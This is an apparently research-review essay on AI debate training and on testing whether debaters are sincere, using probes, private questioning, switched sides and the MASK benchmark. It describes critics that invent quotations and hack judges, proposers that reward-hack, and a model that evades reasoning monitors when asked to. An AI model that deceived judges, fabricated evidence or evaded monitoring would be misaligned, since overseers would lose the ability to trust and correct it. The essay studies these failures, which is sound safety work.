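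One commenter objected that this was not adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial and said they wanted to train models in both this game and a zero-sum one. Because the game was not adversarial, the results show that a weak judge can use an honest second opinion from a stronger model, but not what happens to that opinion when the model is rewarded for winning.

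### What a rising line implies about sincerity

When judges become more accurate as debaters become more skilled, the added skill has helped right answers more than wrong ones. This is evidence against the fear that a skilled debater can make a judge believe anything, but it bears on sincerity only indirectly. If the right answer is easier to defend and debaters may choose their side, a debater that knows the right answer has a reason to defend it. However, the studies in which accuracy rose most clearly with skill did not let debaters choose.

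Arcadia Alignment's proposers did choose their answers, but best-of-n selection doesn't change the model, so it doesn't change what the model believes about them. The result suggests which way training would push a proposer, but doesn't show whether the proposer would come to believe its answers or only learn which ones survive criticism.

The line would rise just the same if proposers defended right answers with bad reasons, or if critics beat wrong answers with invented counterexamples. It also covers only the debaters built so far. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a strong dishonest strategy that their debaters did not find. If so, some of the 84% accuracy came from mistakes by the dishonest side. Arcadia Alignment saw accuracy begin to dip in some conditions with a critic as selection got stronger, which is possibly an early sign of judge hacking.

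A comment on the study by Kenton and colleagues suggests testing this more directly by training a consultant to be convincing and adding a tiny reward for bad answers. If the consultant still gave good answers, training it to be convincing would really favour honesty, but if the tiny reward made it switch to bad answers, its earlier good behaviour would have been luck.

The same idea could be used to measure how strongly debate rewards the truth. Suppose that, between equal debaters, the right answer wins 76% of the time. A debater that can choose its answer, and whose opponent argues the other side, would need a bonus worth more than 52 percentage points of win rate before the wrong answer earned more reward. That measures the reward for being right. To measure the reward for sincerity, the experimenter would have to fix the answer and give the bonus for supporting it with a reason that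 the debater itself thinks is bad. If a very small bonus were enough to make the debater use that reason, the judge would hardly be rewarding good reasons, even if its verdicts were accurate.

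## How to tell whether a debater is sincere

To measure how strongly a judge rewards sincerity, an experimenter has to know which reasons the debater thinks are bad. No method shows this directly. Training statistics are the least direct evidence of the debater's beliefs. Checking its claims, making it switch sides and questioning it in private give more direct evidence, and some researchers try to infer beliefs from a model's written reasoning or internal activity.

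### Signs in a training run

An experimenter with an answer key can keep some questions out of training and test every saved version of the debaters on them. Three changes across those versions suggest judge hacking.

| What changes during training | Probable cause |
|---|---|
| The proposer wins more often but gives fewer right answers | The proposer gets wrong answers past the judge |
| The verdicts agree less with the answer key | Either debater may be misleading the judge |
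| The judge rejects more right answers | The critic is misleading the judge |

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* defines reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient during training. Either debater can cause that fall, so it helps to record rejected correct answers separately. A chart of the proposer's accuracy alone would not have shown the Qwen critic's spurious critiques.

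How fast the coefficient falls may matter more than its starting value. In the DeepMind runs with a weakened judge and a rebuttal, the coefficient started lower than in the main experiment but fell at about the same rate, which may be why the proposer did nearly as well.

An experimenter without an answer key can't reliably detect judge hacking from the length of the judge's evaluations. Evaluations shrank as the unopposed proposer learned to hack the judge, but the weakened judge's evaluations shrank under every protocol, including the one that held up best.

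These figures can also be misleading about the judge. Suppose it rejects 10% of right answers to easy questions and 40% of right answers to hard ones. An early proposer solves 80 easy questions and 10 hard ones, and the judge rejects 12 of the 90 answers, or 13%. A later proposer solves 80 easy questions and 60 hard ones, and the judge rejects 32 of the 140, or 23%. The rate rises even though neither the judge nor the critic has changed. Comparing verdicts on the same solutions avoids this mistake.

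A rising win rate and falling accuracy can show judge hacking, but they don't show whether the proposer believes its argument. The proposer might sincerely accept a faulty shortcut that the judge also finds natural. Training would then make the shortcut more common, which would raise the win rate and lower accuracy.

### Checking quotations and other claims

Software can search a text for each quotation and run each supposed counterexample, and a person or a separate model can check the remaining claims. These checks measure the share of a debater's claims that are false, but a false claim may be an honest mistake. An accurate quotation can also mislead, as when Alice quoted a real line about a different library.

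The count becomes more informative if the experimenter varies what the judge can check. Suppose a critic attacks 100 solutions after being told that nobody will verify its quotations, and 30 of its critiques contain an invented one. It then attacks the same solutions after being told that software will verify every quotation, and only four critiques contain an invented one. Carelessness can't easily explain the difference, since the critic quoted more accurately when it expected to be checked. The DeepMind critic invented quotations for the weakened judge, which suggests that this comparison would be worth making.

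Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) recommend similar comparisons in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit. Smith et al. call this habit conditioned deception, and reserve the term complex deception for an act that someone chooses because of its effect on another's beliefs.

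It is often hard to tell which of these a trained model is doing. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself. Its rewards favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It could have done this by planning or by reflex, and Smith and colleagues expect reflex in a task this narrow.

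They look for strategic deception and leave conditioned deception out of scope, but a test of whether debaters are sincere has to include it. A critic that invents quotations by reflex is point-scoring even though it isn't plotting against the judge, because it pays no attention to whether its reasons are good.

### Making it argue the other side

An experimenter can have one model defend each answer to a question in turn, against the same opponent and before the same judge, and compare how forcefully it argues for each. If it does much worse on one side, it may not believe that side, or that side may be harder to defend.

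Carro and colleagues made this comparison with their four models. In simultaneous debates, each pair of models argued both positions on every question, and the judge read the arguments in both orders, giving 24 verdicts per question. All four models were more persuasive on the side they believed, but the gap varied widely. In debates where the models took turns, the gap was fairly small for OpenAI's o3, the strongest debater, and for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weakest. It was much larger for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had about the same overall rating as Gemini. Inferring disbelief from weak performance would therefore work better for some models than for others, and a model's overall strength as a debater wouldn't predict which.

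An experimenter who took detailed evidence as a sign of sincerity would tend to choose the wrong speech. When GPT-5-chat compared arguments by the same model for opposite sides, it found more evidence and examples in those that went against the model's beliefs. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they don't know whether this applies to language models.

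The disbelieved arguments were also slightly more aggressive. When GPT-5-chat judged which of two arguments attacked the opponent less, it chose the disbelieved one 46.4% of the time. A reader who guessed that the more aggressive speech was the insincere one would therefore be right about 54% of the time. That is distinguishable from chance over many speeches but too unreliable for judging a single one.

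Contradictions between a debater's speeches for opposite sides are a better sign. Suppose a debater calls a newspaper careful with dates in the speech where the paper's notice supports its side, and notoriously unreliable in the speech where the notice supports the other side. The debater can't believe both claims. A scrupulous advocate with an assigned side could emphasise different evidence in each speech, but wouldn't need to contradict itself about the facts. Comparing the speeches therefore tests whether a debater thinks its reasons are good, even when the protocol makes it argue for a position it doesn't believe.

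Language models also contradict themselves by accident. To allow for this, the experimenter can have the model write several speeches for the same side and compare them in pairs. If 10% of same-side pairs contain a contradiction and 40% of opposing pairs do, the change of side accounts for most of the contradictions in the opposing pairs.

### Asking the debater in private

An experimenter can also ask the model a question when it has no reason to argue for a particular answer, then compare its reply with what it says in a debate. *The MASK Benchmark* uses this method outside debate, on 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each example concerns a question with a known answer, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020.

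1. The model receives a pressure prompt, a situation in which a false statement would serve some purpose, such as writing misleading publicity.
2. In separate conversations, it answers a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the proposition is true-or-false, it also answers two indirect questions.
3. Another model works out which answer each response commits to. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a different answer under pressure counts as a lie.

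Across the 30 models tested on the benchmark, published lying rates range from 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for xAI's Grok 2. On 150 hand-labelled examples, the automatic procedure agreed with the human labels 86.4% of the time. In another check, the researchers asked GPT-4o to drop its role and say whether its last answer had been true. Excluding evasive answers, its reports agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of cases.

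Across 27 models, the accuracy of the neutral answers rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A researcher therefore can't use accuracy as a measure of honesty. The models differed in many other ways, so the negative correlation doesn't show that scale makes models lie.

Honesty scores need careful reading because models often evade the question. MASK's headline score is the share of examples without a lie, which is 73.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But no model gave an explicitly honest answer more than 46% of the time, so at least 27% of Claude's results must have been evasions or cases where it had no consistent belief. A debater that changes the subject whenever the truth would hurt its case would also score well, and MASK doesn't count omissions as lies either.

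Later models' scores vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports a score of 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and around 45% for the other models it compares. Researchers can also change a model's honesty without changing the questions it is asked. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity as it writes. The method raised the share of honest answers given by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%.

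A developer could run MASK before and after debate training to see whether learning to win makes a model more willing to lie outside debates. But a good result might not mean the model is honest in debates. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared nine models' lying rates on MASK with how often they faked an answer instead of complying or refusing, and found no significant relationship. *Lies We Can See* (2026) also found no significant relationship between 12 models' MASK scores and their success as the impostor in a game of deception. With so few models, either comparison could miss a moderate relationship. Still, questioning the debater about the same answers it argues over is a more direct test.

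### A worked example with one critic

Suppose an experimenter collects 100 solutions known to be correct. Before each debate, the critic privately judges the solution five times, in response to differently worded questions and with nothing at stake. It then debates under rules that let it concede. These invented results compare an early version of the critic with a late one.

| Critic's private view | Early critic: solutions | Early critic: attacks | Late critic: solutions | Late critic: attacks |
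|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the solution every time | 60 | 15 | 80 | 60 |
| Gives inconsistent answers | 25 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Rejects the solution every time | 15 | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **100** | **45** | **100** | **79** |

The critic conceded 55 right answers early in training and only 21 later. Its private views improved over the same period, so the fall doesn't mean that it got worse at recognising right answers. Late in training, it attacked 75% of the solutions it privately accepted, up from 25% early on. Of the late critic's 79 attacks, 60 contradicted its private view, eight look like honest mistakes, and 11 were on solutions about which it had no settled view.

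The experimenter also needs wrong solutions, because a critic that conceded everything would get a perfect score on this table. Wrong solutions can also be used to test whether the critic believes its own reasons. Suppose the late critic attacks 95 of 100 wrong solutions and privately judges all 95 to be wrong. The experimenter then shows it each of its objections without naming the author, and asks whether the objection identifies an error that changes the answer. If the critic endorses only 70 of them, then in the other 25 cases it believed the solution was wrong but argued for that conclusion with an objection it doesn't believe.

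To test concessions, the experimenter can privately ask the critic whether it still holds each objection after the proposer has replied. Suppose the critic privately gives up 40 objections but withdraws only six in its next speech. Some of the 40 may be random changes of mind. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of models that discuss questions in a group, controls for this by asking some models to reconsider when shown only their own earlier answer. If the critic gives up eight objections without seeing a reply, then the replies probably persuaded it to drop about 32 of the 40, and it kept quiet about most of those.

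None of this works if the instructions determine the result. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that they were "not allowed to concede or abandon your stance". A debater that never concedes under that rule may just be obeying it. A critic that speaks only once cannot withdraw anything, so testing it for concessions would require adding another turn to the protocol.

Private answers can also misrepresent what the critic thinks. If both roles share the same weights, training the model to attack may change how it judges solutions in private. A critic that learned to reject right answers even in private, with nothing at stake, would look more sincere in this table, although its judgement had got worse. A capable model might also recognise the private question as a test and adjust its answer.

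### Reading the written reasoning

Debaters that reason privately before they speak may write down their view without anyone asking. A separate model can read this reasoning, judge whether the debater accepts the solution, and compare that judgment with the speech. If a critic privately works through a proof, writes that every step is right, and then announces a fatal flaw in its speech, it has almost certainly argued against its own view. Smith and colleagues regard a written statement of intent to deceive as a generally unambiguous label.

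The absence of such a statement proves much less, because a critic may attack a solution by reflex without considering whether it is right. If researchers label every case without one as honest, they also can't tell whether a test detects deception in general or only deception put into words. Reading the reasoning is probably most useful for problems too hard to check without writing out the steps, such as some mathematics problems, because the written reasoning is then likely to include the critic's own check.

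OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company monitors the model's written reasoning during internal use, but considers alignment (training the model not to misbehave) the "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer of protection. Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, is less likely to put incriminating information in it, and can sometimes evade monitors when testers ask it to. OpenAI still wants to keep written reasoning useful for monitoring, but concludes that developers also need other ways to audit models.

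These findings don't show that Astra ordinarily hides its intentions, because they came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. In other evaluations, it was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. But the findings do mean that if a critic makes fewer incriminating remarks during debate training, it may be bluffing less often or it may have stopped writing that it is bluffing.

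### How researchers train a deception probe

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read something from a model's internal activity. At each layer, the model represents every token of text as a long list of numbers, *h*. A typical deception probe assigns a weight to each number and calculates

P(deceptive) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes of this kind in five steps.

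1. They took about 200 short statements of fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal.
2. They presented each statement to Google's Gemma 2 9B as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive.
3. They recorded the activity at one layer for all but the last five tokens, so that the probe couldn't learn whether the statement turned out to be true.
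4. They fitted the weights so that the probe predicted which instruction the model had received.
5. They tested the probe on responses from ten other datasets, with labels for which were deceptive.

They report the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who developed this method in 2025, reported AUCs above 0.96 for cases such as concealed insider trading. Natarajan and colleagues found much more variation.

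| Kind of deception | Standard probe | Best probe for that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction to lie in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| **Average of all ten datasets** | **0.689** | **0.797** |

The last column is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how it performed. A single probe chosen in advance for all the datasets averaged 0.721. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation among 2,000 probes, far more than the layer or the training facts. The researchers wrote separate instructions for bluffing, exaggerating and hiding things. A debate critic might do all three in one speech, so a probe that finds one may miss another.

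An AUC of 0.374 is worse than guessing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers one explanation for such results in probes trained to recognise truth. If all the training examples come from a model following honest instructions, the true answer is always also the answer the model is supposed to give, so the examples can't show which of the two the probe has learned to recognise. When the model is instructed to lie, the two answers differ, and a probe with an AUC of 0.3 for the true answer has an AUC of 0.7 for the answer the model is supposed to give.

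Debaters are told which answer to defend, so a probe that seems to show that a debater believes its case might have detected only the assigned side. The experimenter can check by assigning the same debater each side in turn. If the probe's reading changes with the assignment, it isn't measuring belief, unless the assignment itself changed what the debater believed.

Training can also spoil a probe by accident. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2026 result by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced the average AUC outside the training domain to 0.376 across four models. The training did not reward fooling the probe. An experimenter who fits a probe to the first version of a debater therefore has to retest the probe on later versions.

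Debaters also change their style during training. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests probes on honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including sarcasm and pirate talk, and compares each probe with a classifier that uses only the words. This comparison is essential for a critic that has started using bold type and capitals, because if the classifier performs as well as the probe, the probe may have learned to detect emphatic prose.

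Other probes read a model's internal activity after a follow-up question. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes one that adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in "No" as the model's answer, and reads the activity at that point. An experimenter could ask the same question about a critique, although the model would then be answering a question that never came up in the debate.

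Internal readings can also cast doubt on a concession. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied groups of models that exchange answers until they agree. Answering each question required an intermediate fact, which the paper calls a bridge. In three of four models, agents that switched to the majority's answer still represented the bridge behind their original answer, along with the one behind the new answer. They may have agreed only outwardly, or they may have retained the old bridge without believing it, as a person can remember a rejected argument. The paper describes the bridge as a represented premise, "not a belief".

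### Why an accurate test can raise many false alarms

Suppose 10% of debaters are insincere, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the sincere ones. Out of 1,000 debaters, it flags 90 of the 100 insincere ones and 45 of the 900 sincere ones. Only 90 of its 135 alarms are right, which is two thirds. In general, if *b* is the share of insincere debaters, *s* the share of them that the test catches, and *f* the share of sincere debaters it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are right is

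*bs* / ( *bs* + (1 − *b*)*f* )

The same test's flags would be correct 95% of the time if half the debaters were insincere, but only 15% of the time if one in a hundred were. The test is more useful for clearing debaters. In the original example, only ten of the 865 debaters it doesn't flag, a little over 1%, are insincere.

A second test with the same error rates helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Among the 135 flagged debaters, it would flag 81 of the insincere ones and about two of the sincere ones, so nearly all the debaters flagged by both tests would be insincere. But independence is hard to get. A probe, a reader of the debater's private reasoning and a human reviewer could all wrongly flag a sincere debater because its style is unusually aggressive.

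A real probe with an excellent AUC can do worse than the invented test. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims had an AUC of 0.979 on records of a Gemini model's work. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained a falsified claim. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%. The probe read the internal activity of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed Gemini's records, so even its correct flags show only that the records contain signs of falsification, not what Gemini believed.

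Suppose a debater speaks six times and the probe's mistakes are independent from turn to turn. With a 2% error rate per turn, the probe would flag about 11% of sincere debaters at least once. If 10% of debaters are insincere, only about 36% of its alarms would be right. The stricter 1% threshold would lower that to 26%, because it misses so many insincere debaters.

All these calculations assume that someone already knows the test's error rates, which requires a set of debaters known to be sincere or insincere. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples needed for strategic deception. Researchers can easily instruct a model to lie, but a probe that detects instructed lying may not detect bluffing that a critic learned because it was rewarded. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest, the AUC was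 at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. The models' activity therefore contained signs that matched the labels, but a researcher studying debate would first have to find out which critiques are sincere.

### What a model believes when its answers vary

Comparing a debater's statements with its beliefs assumes that it has beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* defines a belief as the answer a model consistently gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to lie, provided its answers to related questions agree. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the capital. Larger models pass these consistency checks more often. When a model fails them, the benchmark records no belief and doesn't count the model's statement as a lie.

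Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a weak check of sincerity, because its answers can be consistent and still depend heavily on the wording. Carro and colleagues asked each question six times and calculated the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when they all agree and about 1.10 when they are spread evenly over the two positions and a refusal. The average for each model was between 0.011 and 0.021. GPT-4o's highest entropy was 0.45, equivalent to five answers one way and one the other. But rewording the questions led at least one of the four models to change its answer on more than half of them.

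A model may also believe different things in different conversations. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, and found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise in ordinary conversation. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They think the plain instruction may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but sincere. Similarly, a debater might come to believe the arguments it reads for its assigned side. Someone who compared its arguments with its answer in a separate conversation would then wrongly conclude that it was lying, because that answer would no longer represent its view.

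MASK prompts seem to produce acting more than belief. One makes the model a secret service agent with reason to hide a security breach from the President, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it with stage directions about its posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Google's models whether such instructions were likely in real use, all except Gemma judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than real prompts. After a MASK scenario, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. If the model takes the whole exchange as fiction, it probably does not mean to deceive anyone.

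A debater could treat debate as a game in which everyone expects advocacy. That might excuse a one-sided speech, since the judge knows that the protocol assigns sides, but it wouldn't excuse an invented quotation, because the judge relies on quotations being real.

To tell acting from a change of belief, the experimenter can ask the model for its view of a solution before the debate, during it, and after telling the model that the debate is over. Suppose a critic accepts the solution beforehand and rejects it during the debate. If it accepts the solution again afterwards, it was probably playing its part. If it still rejects the solution, and avoids the disputed step when it solves a similar problem, it has more likely changed its mind. Asking only during the debate isn't enough, because a model that is keeping up a lie may repeat it to the questioner.

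Sincerity is even harder to judge on moral questions, because there is no answer key. Carro and colleagues discuss a proposal by Kabir and colleagues to measure the depth of a belief by how well it withstands argument. By that measure, a model that switches to the judge's side has only a shallow belief. But a model with a firm belief might also switch because it was told to persuade the judge.

Some tests of sincerity don't require knowing what the model believes. The experimenter can keep the question and evidence the same and change only which side earns the reward. If a debater calls a step sound when rewarded for defending the solution, and fatally flawed when rewarded for attacking it, at least one of these statements was insincere, whichever it believed.

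A critic that raises the same objection to everything could pass this test, so the experimenter should also vary the solution. For example, the experimenter can take a solution with a real error, let the critic object, repair the step it objected to, and present the solution again. If the critic still calls that step wrong, it isn't responding to the mathematics.

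## Whether the critic must be sincere, and rules that reward it

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the post that announced their experiments, Google DeepMind's researchers write that they mostly don't care what the critic does, as long as the proposer's first answer, which is all they keep after training, is correct and aligned. So they would not necessarily try to stop a trained critic from lying if tests showed that it did. Other researchers see the critic's bluffing as a flaw in the rules, and several have proposed changes that would reward honesty.

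### A critic that nobody deploys

No user reads the critic's speeches, so its lies can mislead only the judge. A sincere critic can do harm too, because it doesn't challenge wrong answers that it believes. Suppose a critic believes 20 out of 100 wrong solutions. If it is sincere, it tells the judge that all 20 are right, and a judge weaker than the critic will probably believe it. A critic that has to attack every solution must point to some part of each one, and in some of those 20 cases the judge will look there and find the error. One of the DeepMind critic's prompts forbids calling a solution correct, on the grounds that mistakes are hard to isolate and the critic may have missed one.

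False attacks may also do less damage than one would expect, since a critic that is equally harsh on every attempt at a problem doesn't change how the attempts rank. The DeepMind team calls the protocol conservative because a solution earns a high reward only if it convinces the judge despite the critic. In their main experiment, the proposer improved while the critic bluffed.

I think the comparison with a defence lawyer supports less than the team wants it to. A defence lawyer may present a one-sided case but may not forge documents, and a court relies on that rule. The DeepMind critic is allowed to lie outright, so its judge lacks that protection.

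### What a lying critic might cost

The proposer and the critic are often the same model. In the DeepMind runs, roughly half of each training batch rewarded the model for solutions and the other half for critiques, and both halves updated the same weights. A model that learns to invent quotations as a critic might become more likely to invent things elsewhere.

In their case for debate, the DeepMind researchers worry that if training rewards a coding agent for tampering with the tests its code has to pass, the agent may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. Rewarding a critic for successful lies could teach it the same thing. In a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), David Africa, a former champion debater who has run debate experiments, similarly thinks that training a model in the persona of an aggressive debater might "leak bad propensities".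 He adds that many people he knows of became unpleasant after debating for long periods.

It is still a conjecture that habits learned as critic carry over to the proposer. The nearest evidence is mildly reassuring, since the debate-trained proposer's first answers did not contain the fake judge's remarks that the unopposed proposer had learned to write. But these answers were solutions to mathematics problems, which give a model little chance to show that it has become less honest in general. A better test would train one pair of debaters with shared weights and another with separate weights, then put both proposers in situations where lying would be rewarded.

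The DeepMind post suggests that a developer could also use the critic after training, by sometimes running the whole debate to catch misbehaviour by a deployed model. A critic that reports a catastrophic flaw in everything would be useless for that.

The DeepMind runs without word limits and the Qwen judge's worsening verdicts are direct evidence that spurious critiques can corrupt the reward. A lying critic is therefore tolerable only while the judge still scores right answers above wrong ones. The DeepMind team had to impose a word limit on the critic to preserve that ranking, and nobody has measured how many substantive objections the limit blocks.

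Both teams noticed how bluffing affected verdicts because they had answer keys. Research plans have no answer key, so if a developer trained debaters to write them, the proposer's acceptance rate would fall whether the critic was finding more flaws or inventing more. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* predicts that judges will find plausible arguments harder to resist on such questions, which is reasonable but untested.

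In one of the paper's side experiments, the team cut the training set to a fifth of its size. On new problems, this reduced the reward much more for a proposer trained on the answer key than for an unopposed proposer trained to convince the judge. The team infers that a judge makes similar mistakes on many kinds of questions, while mathematical skills are more specific, so a proposer could learn a widely effective trick from a few exploitable questions. It seems likely that a critic could learn a stock objection in the same way, though the experiment didn't include a critic. For questions without an answer key, the team suggests checking the results with a stronger model kept out of training, though this would help only where the same arguments don't mislead the stronger model.

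Leaving the critic untrained might avoid these problems. That worked well enough when Arcadia Alignment selected among ready-made answers, but not in the DeepMind team's preliminary training runs. If the critic has to be trained, what it learns depends on the rules.

### Cross-examining a copy of the opponent

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI looked for debate rules under which honest experts would reliably beat dishonest ones. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates between people about tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not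 to understand them, and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case.

The team then divided debates into rounds. Each debater made a short argument of two to four claims, objected to the other's argument, and either accepted or contested the objections to its own. A contested objection became the subject of the next round, and the last, narrowest dispute decided the whole debate. These rules made it harder for debaters to change the subject, but dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words.

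One debater claimed that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement need not, so the water may not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in its displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack, and an honest opponent had trouble explaining the switch in 250 characters.

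Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from the moment just after it made a claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent will attack later, so it has to choose a meaning when asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The opponent can then attack the part of the argument that this meaning makes false or, if the answers are inconsistent, show the judge the contradiction. In the idealised theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

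The cross-examination rule might work well against the Qwen critic, which complained that solutions were incomplete. The proposer could ask an earlier copy of the critic whether the final answer was wrong. If the copy said no, the complaint would give the judge no reason to reject the answer. If it said yes, the proposer could ask which step was wrong. The rule would also make it harder for the critic to call a proposal correct in its first speech and incorrect in its last.

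Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in their practice debates, but they report no success rate. They couldn't copy human debaters, so they relied on good faith. If an answer surprised the opponent, the players went back to the earlier round, settled what the debater had meant, and replayed the debate from there. A language model is easy to copy by showing it only the earlier part of the transcript, but the training experiments described so far did not use cross-examination.

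Debaters could respond by giving evasive answers, or by telling the same lie every time. The questioner can also cheat. The OpenAI rules let it ask about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If an honest debater gives a muddled answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Showing the judge all ten answers would make this less misleading, but the judge would have more to read. Cross-examination also doesn't help when neither debater knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano took up that problem next, in *Debate update*.

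Training may not settle under this rule either. A debater does better when its own copies agree with each other and when it surprises its opponent, but in self-play the opponent is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which partners must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on one. They suspect this game has no equilibrium.

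They also told judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, so a single proven lie would lose the debate. But early in training both debaters may lie, and telling fewer lies might then go unrewarded. A commenter replied that the debater who lies more often will usually be caught first, so training would still somewhat favour the more honest one.

### Making it pay to concede

Ethan Elasky points out in a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* that the critic in the proposer-critic form has no reason to concede unless it is rewarded for doing so. The simplest fix is to give a conceding critic a fixed share *c* of the reward and the proposer the rest. The critic then does best to attack only when its chance of winning is greater than *c*.

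The less competent critic in an earlier example got 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones rejected. With a reward for conceding, *c*, anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, that critic would attack the wrong answers and concede the right ones. But a critic's chance of success varies between questions. Suppose its best bluff against one right answer works 40% of the time, and it has found a subtle error in another answer that it can explain successfully only 20% of the time. Then *c* must be above 0.4 to deter the bluff but below 0.2 for the critic to point out the error, so no fixed reward gets both cases right.

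The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes scoring each exchange separately. One side makes a proposal, and the two then take turns. The judge decides whether each new statement defeats the previous one, assuming nobody will defeat the new one. If it does, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0. The points add up, and the debate has some chance of ending after each turn.

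In the essay's example, someone asks how to spend $100. One debater suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues. The judge agrees, so the first debater has −2 and the second has +1. The first debater answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues hardly eat doughnuts. The judge agrees with this too, the second debater concedes, and both finish with −1.

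Suppose the debate continues after each turn with probability *q*, and an honest opponent can always refute a false statement. A debater with no honest reply left can concede and score 0 from then on. Or it can make a convincing false rebuttal, which gains 1 point but loses 2 if the opponent gets to answer, for an average of

1 − 2*q*

If *q* is 0.9, this is −0.8, so conceding is better. If a defeat took away only 1 point, the average would be 1 − *q*, or +0.1, and a debater would gain by lying in the hope of having the last word. Points from earlier turns don't affect this choice, so a debater that has already lied still does better to stop. When a single verdict decides the whole debate, by contrast, a losing debater would lose nothing more by bluffing.

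Honest play is therefore an equilibrium whenever *q* is above one half. A critic loses 0.8 points on average by attacking a true proposal but gains 1 by exposing a false one, because the proposer then does better by conceding than by lying again.

The same scoring can have a dishonest equilibrium. Suppose for every statement, true or false, there is some rebuttal the judge will accept at first. The proposer answers any criticism with a false rebuttal, and the critic always concedes. If the critic tried a true criticism instead, it would gain 1 point and then, nine times out of ten, lose 2, so it is better off staying quiet. The proposer can safely keep lying because the critic would concede after the false rebuttal, so it can also open with a falsehood. Rohin Shah, later an author of the DeepMind paper, raised this problem in the comments.

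A developer couldn't tell these equilibria apart from the scores. In both, the proposer speaks, the critic concedes, and each scores 0.

The debaters' early habits may decide where training ends up. A true criticism is worth 1 − 2*r* to the critic, where *r* is the chance that the opponent answers it with a false rebuttal that the judge accepts. If untrained proposers manage this 60% of the time, the criticism is worth −0.2 on average, so the critic learns to withhold criticisms that might have taught proposers to be accurate. Training rewards honest criticism only if *r* is below one half, and the essay's author concedes in the comments that this is hard to achieve in every case. Even when training approaches the honest equilibrium, quick concessions leave the debaters with little practice at refuting lies.

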